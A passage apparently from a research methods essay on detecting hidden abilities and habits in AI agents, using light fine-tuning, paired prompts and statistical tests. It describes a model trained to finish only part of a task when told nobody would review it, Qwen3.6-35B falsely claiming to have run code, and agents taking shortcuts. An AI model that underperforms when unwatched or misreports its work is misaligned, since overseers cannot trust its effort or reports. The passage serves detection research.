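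*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

The number of examples can be misleading, however. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove a lot of uncertainty about an underlying rule, and that a model may improve quickly at first just by learning the answer format.

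Taylor's experiment shows that this test can easily produce false alarms. A single demonstration also raised the scores of two ordinary models by 10 percentage points, each on one test. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always replied the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves. On another test, one model with a hidden ability gained about 35 points, although the password raised its score by only 13. Researchers should therefore give the same training to a model without the suspected problem and check whether the suspect model gains clearly more.

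Leaving the final answers out of the training, as Igbinedion and colleagues did, reduces the risk of teaching solutions but does not remove it.

### Training towards the suspected habit

Training can also test for a tendency directly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on examples of the unwanted behaviour and measure how readily it picks the behaviour up. They update only a fraction of an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, and calculate

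recovered share = behaviour score with limited training / behaviour score with full training.

A model that already has the tendency should reach a high share with fewer trainable weights. In one test case that closely resembles early stopping, researchers trained a small model to complete only about 25% to 60% of a list of items when its instructions said that nobody would review the answer. They could not distinguish this model from a control model using ten kinds of prompt designed to expose hidden behaviour.

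Limited training distinguished them, but this "laziness" was hard to detect. The difference was greatest when the researchers trained 10–50% of the weights, compared with 3–10% for most of the other behaviours. In a comparison that trained only 5%, even the lazy model struggled to learn laziness, so a researcher who tried only that setting could have missed a habit the model certainly had.

The method also worked on a habit that nobody had deliberately added. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adapter on examples of such claims, the recovered share was 0.64. The share was zero for angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in this model. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a real tendency or reports a false one, and they did not test it on long agent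 runs.

### An invented example with 100 tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks that each fit within its real budget. Researchers run every task once with the ordinary prompt and once with a message saying that the agent has a much larger budget. The real budget stays the same. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Outcome | Ordinary prompt | Told it has more room |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 40 | 62 |
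| Stopped early | 35 | 8 |
| Made an error and failed | 25 | 30 |

The agent completed 22 more tasks without learning anything about how to do them. This is good evidence that a lack of skill did not cause all 60 of the original failures, and it suggests that stopping early had reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. But it does not show that the agent could have completed all 35 of the tasks it abandoned, since errors rose from 25 to 30 as it stopped early less often.

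These totals don't reveal which tasks changed. The agent might have gained 22 tasks and lost none, or gained 60 and lost 38 that it had completed before. Matching the two runs of each task might give this result:

| With the ordinary prompt | Then completed | Then stopped early | Then failed by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed (40) | 36 | 1 | 3 |
| Stopped early (35) | 22 | 6 | 7 |
| Failed by error (25) | 4 | 1 | 20 |

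Here the agent completed 26 tasks that it had previously failed, and failed 4 that it had previously completed. Most of the newly completed tasks were ones it had abandoned, as we would expect if the message reduced early stopping. Another 7 abandoned tasks now ended in errors, so early stopping was not the only problem on those tasks.

McNemar's test, which Taylor and colleagues used to verify that their models had hidden abilities, compares the gains with the losses and leaves out the tasks that did not change. If the message had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 26 to 4 would occur about 6 times in 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the net gain runs from about 12 to 32 percentage points. If the agent had gained 42 tasks and lost 20, the net gain would be the same, but the interval would widen to about 7 to 37.

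Pairing alone cannot show which tasks the message helped. If an agent completes a task 40% of the time under either prompt, there is a 24% chance it will fail the first run and complete the second (0.6 × 0.4). Running each task five times under each prompt would help. Success probably depends on the message if the agent completes a task in none of five ordinary runs and in all five runs with the message, but probably doesn't if the agent completes it twice under each prompt.

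The agent's own explanations need checking too. Suppose it mentioned a lack of room in 25 of the 35 early stops but not in the other 10. With the message, it completes 16 of the 25 (64%) and 6 of the 10 (60%). The stated reason therefore barely predicts which tasks the message will help the agent complete, and counting such statements would have given a poor estimate of how many failures a false belief caused.

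A reliable gain could mean that the message corrected a false belief or that it worked as encouragement. Adding a group told only to keep working would help to separate these explanations, but the comparison would not show which part of training, if any, produced the early stops.

The 38 remaining failures are not evidence of 38 capacity limits. In the 8 early stops, the agent may have distrusted the message, followed a habit of checking in with users, or not known how to continue. The 30 errors could come from missing skills, copied mistakes, a bad plan or chance. The researchers know only that this message, at this strength, did not produce a success in one run of each task.

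The next test could clean the history of the 30 runs that ended in errors, or enforce a step that the agent had skipped. The researchers would also have to rerun the same tasks with the message and no further change. If each of the 38 had a 20% chance of success, about 8 would succeed on a second attempt without a new remedy, and the researchers could easily credit the remedy for those successes.

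### Choosing a test

The best test depends on the suspected cause, and its result is only as good as its control for the main confounder.

| Test | Cause it can detect | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same task | Chance variation between runs | A habit can cause the same failure every time, just as a limit can |
| Change the believed budget only | A false belief about remaining room | The message may encourage more work, or the real limit may matter |
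| Clean the history | Imitation of earlier mistakes | A correction may reveal part of the solution |
| Restate the plan | An instruction that has lost its influence | The reminder may prompt extra thinking |
| Enforce the plan in code | A skipped step that the agent can carry out | The code may supply structure or extra attempts |
| Ask plainly for full effort | Low effort by default | The request may also make the task clearer |
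| Close the shortcut or make it costly | A shortcut taken when honest work was possible | A stricter check may provide useful information |
| Fine-tune lightly | An unused ability or an existing tendency | Training may teach the skill or the habit |
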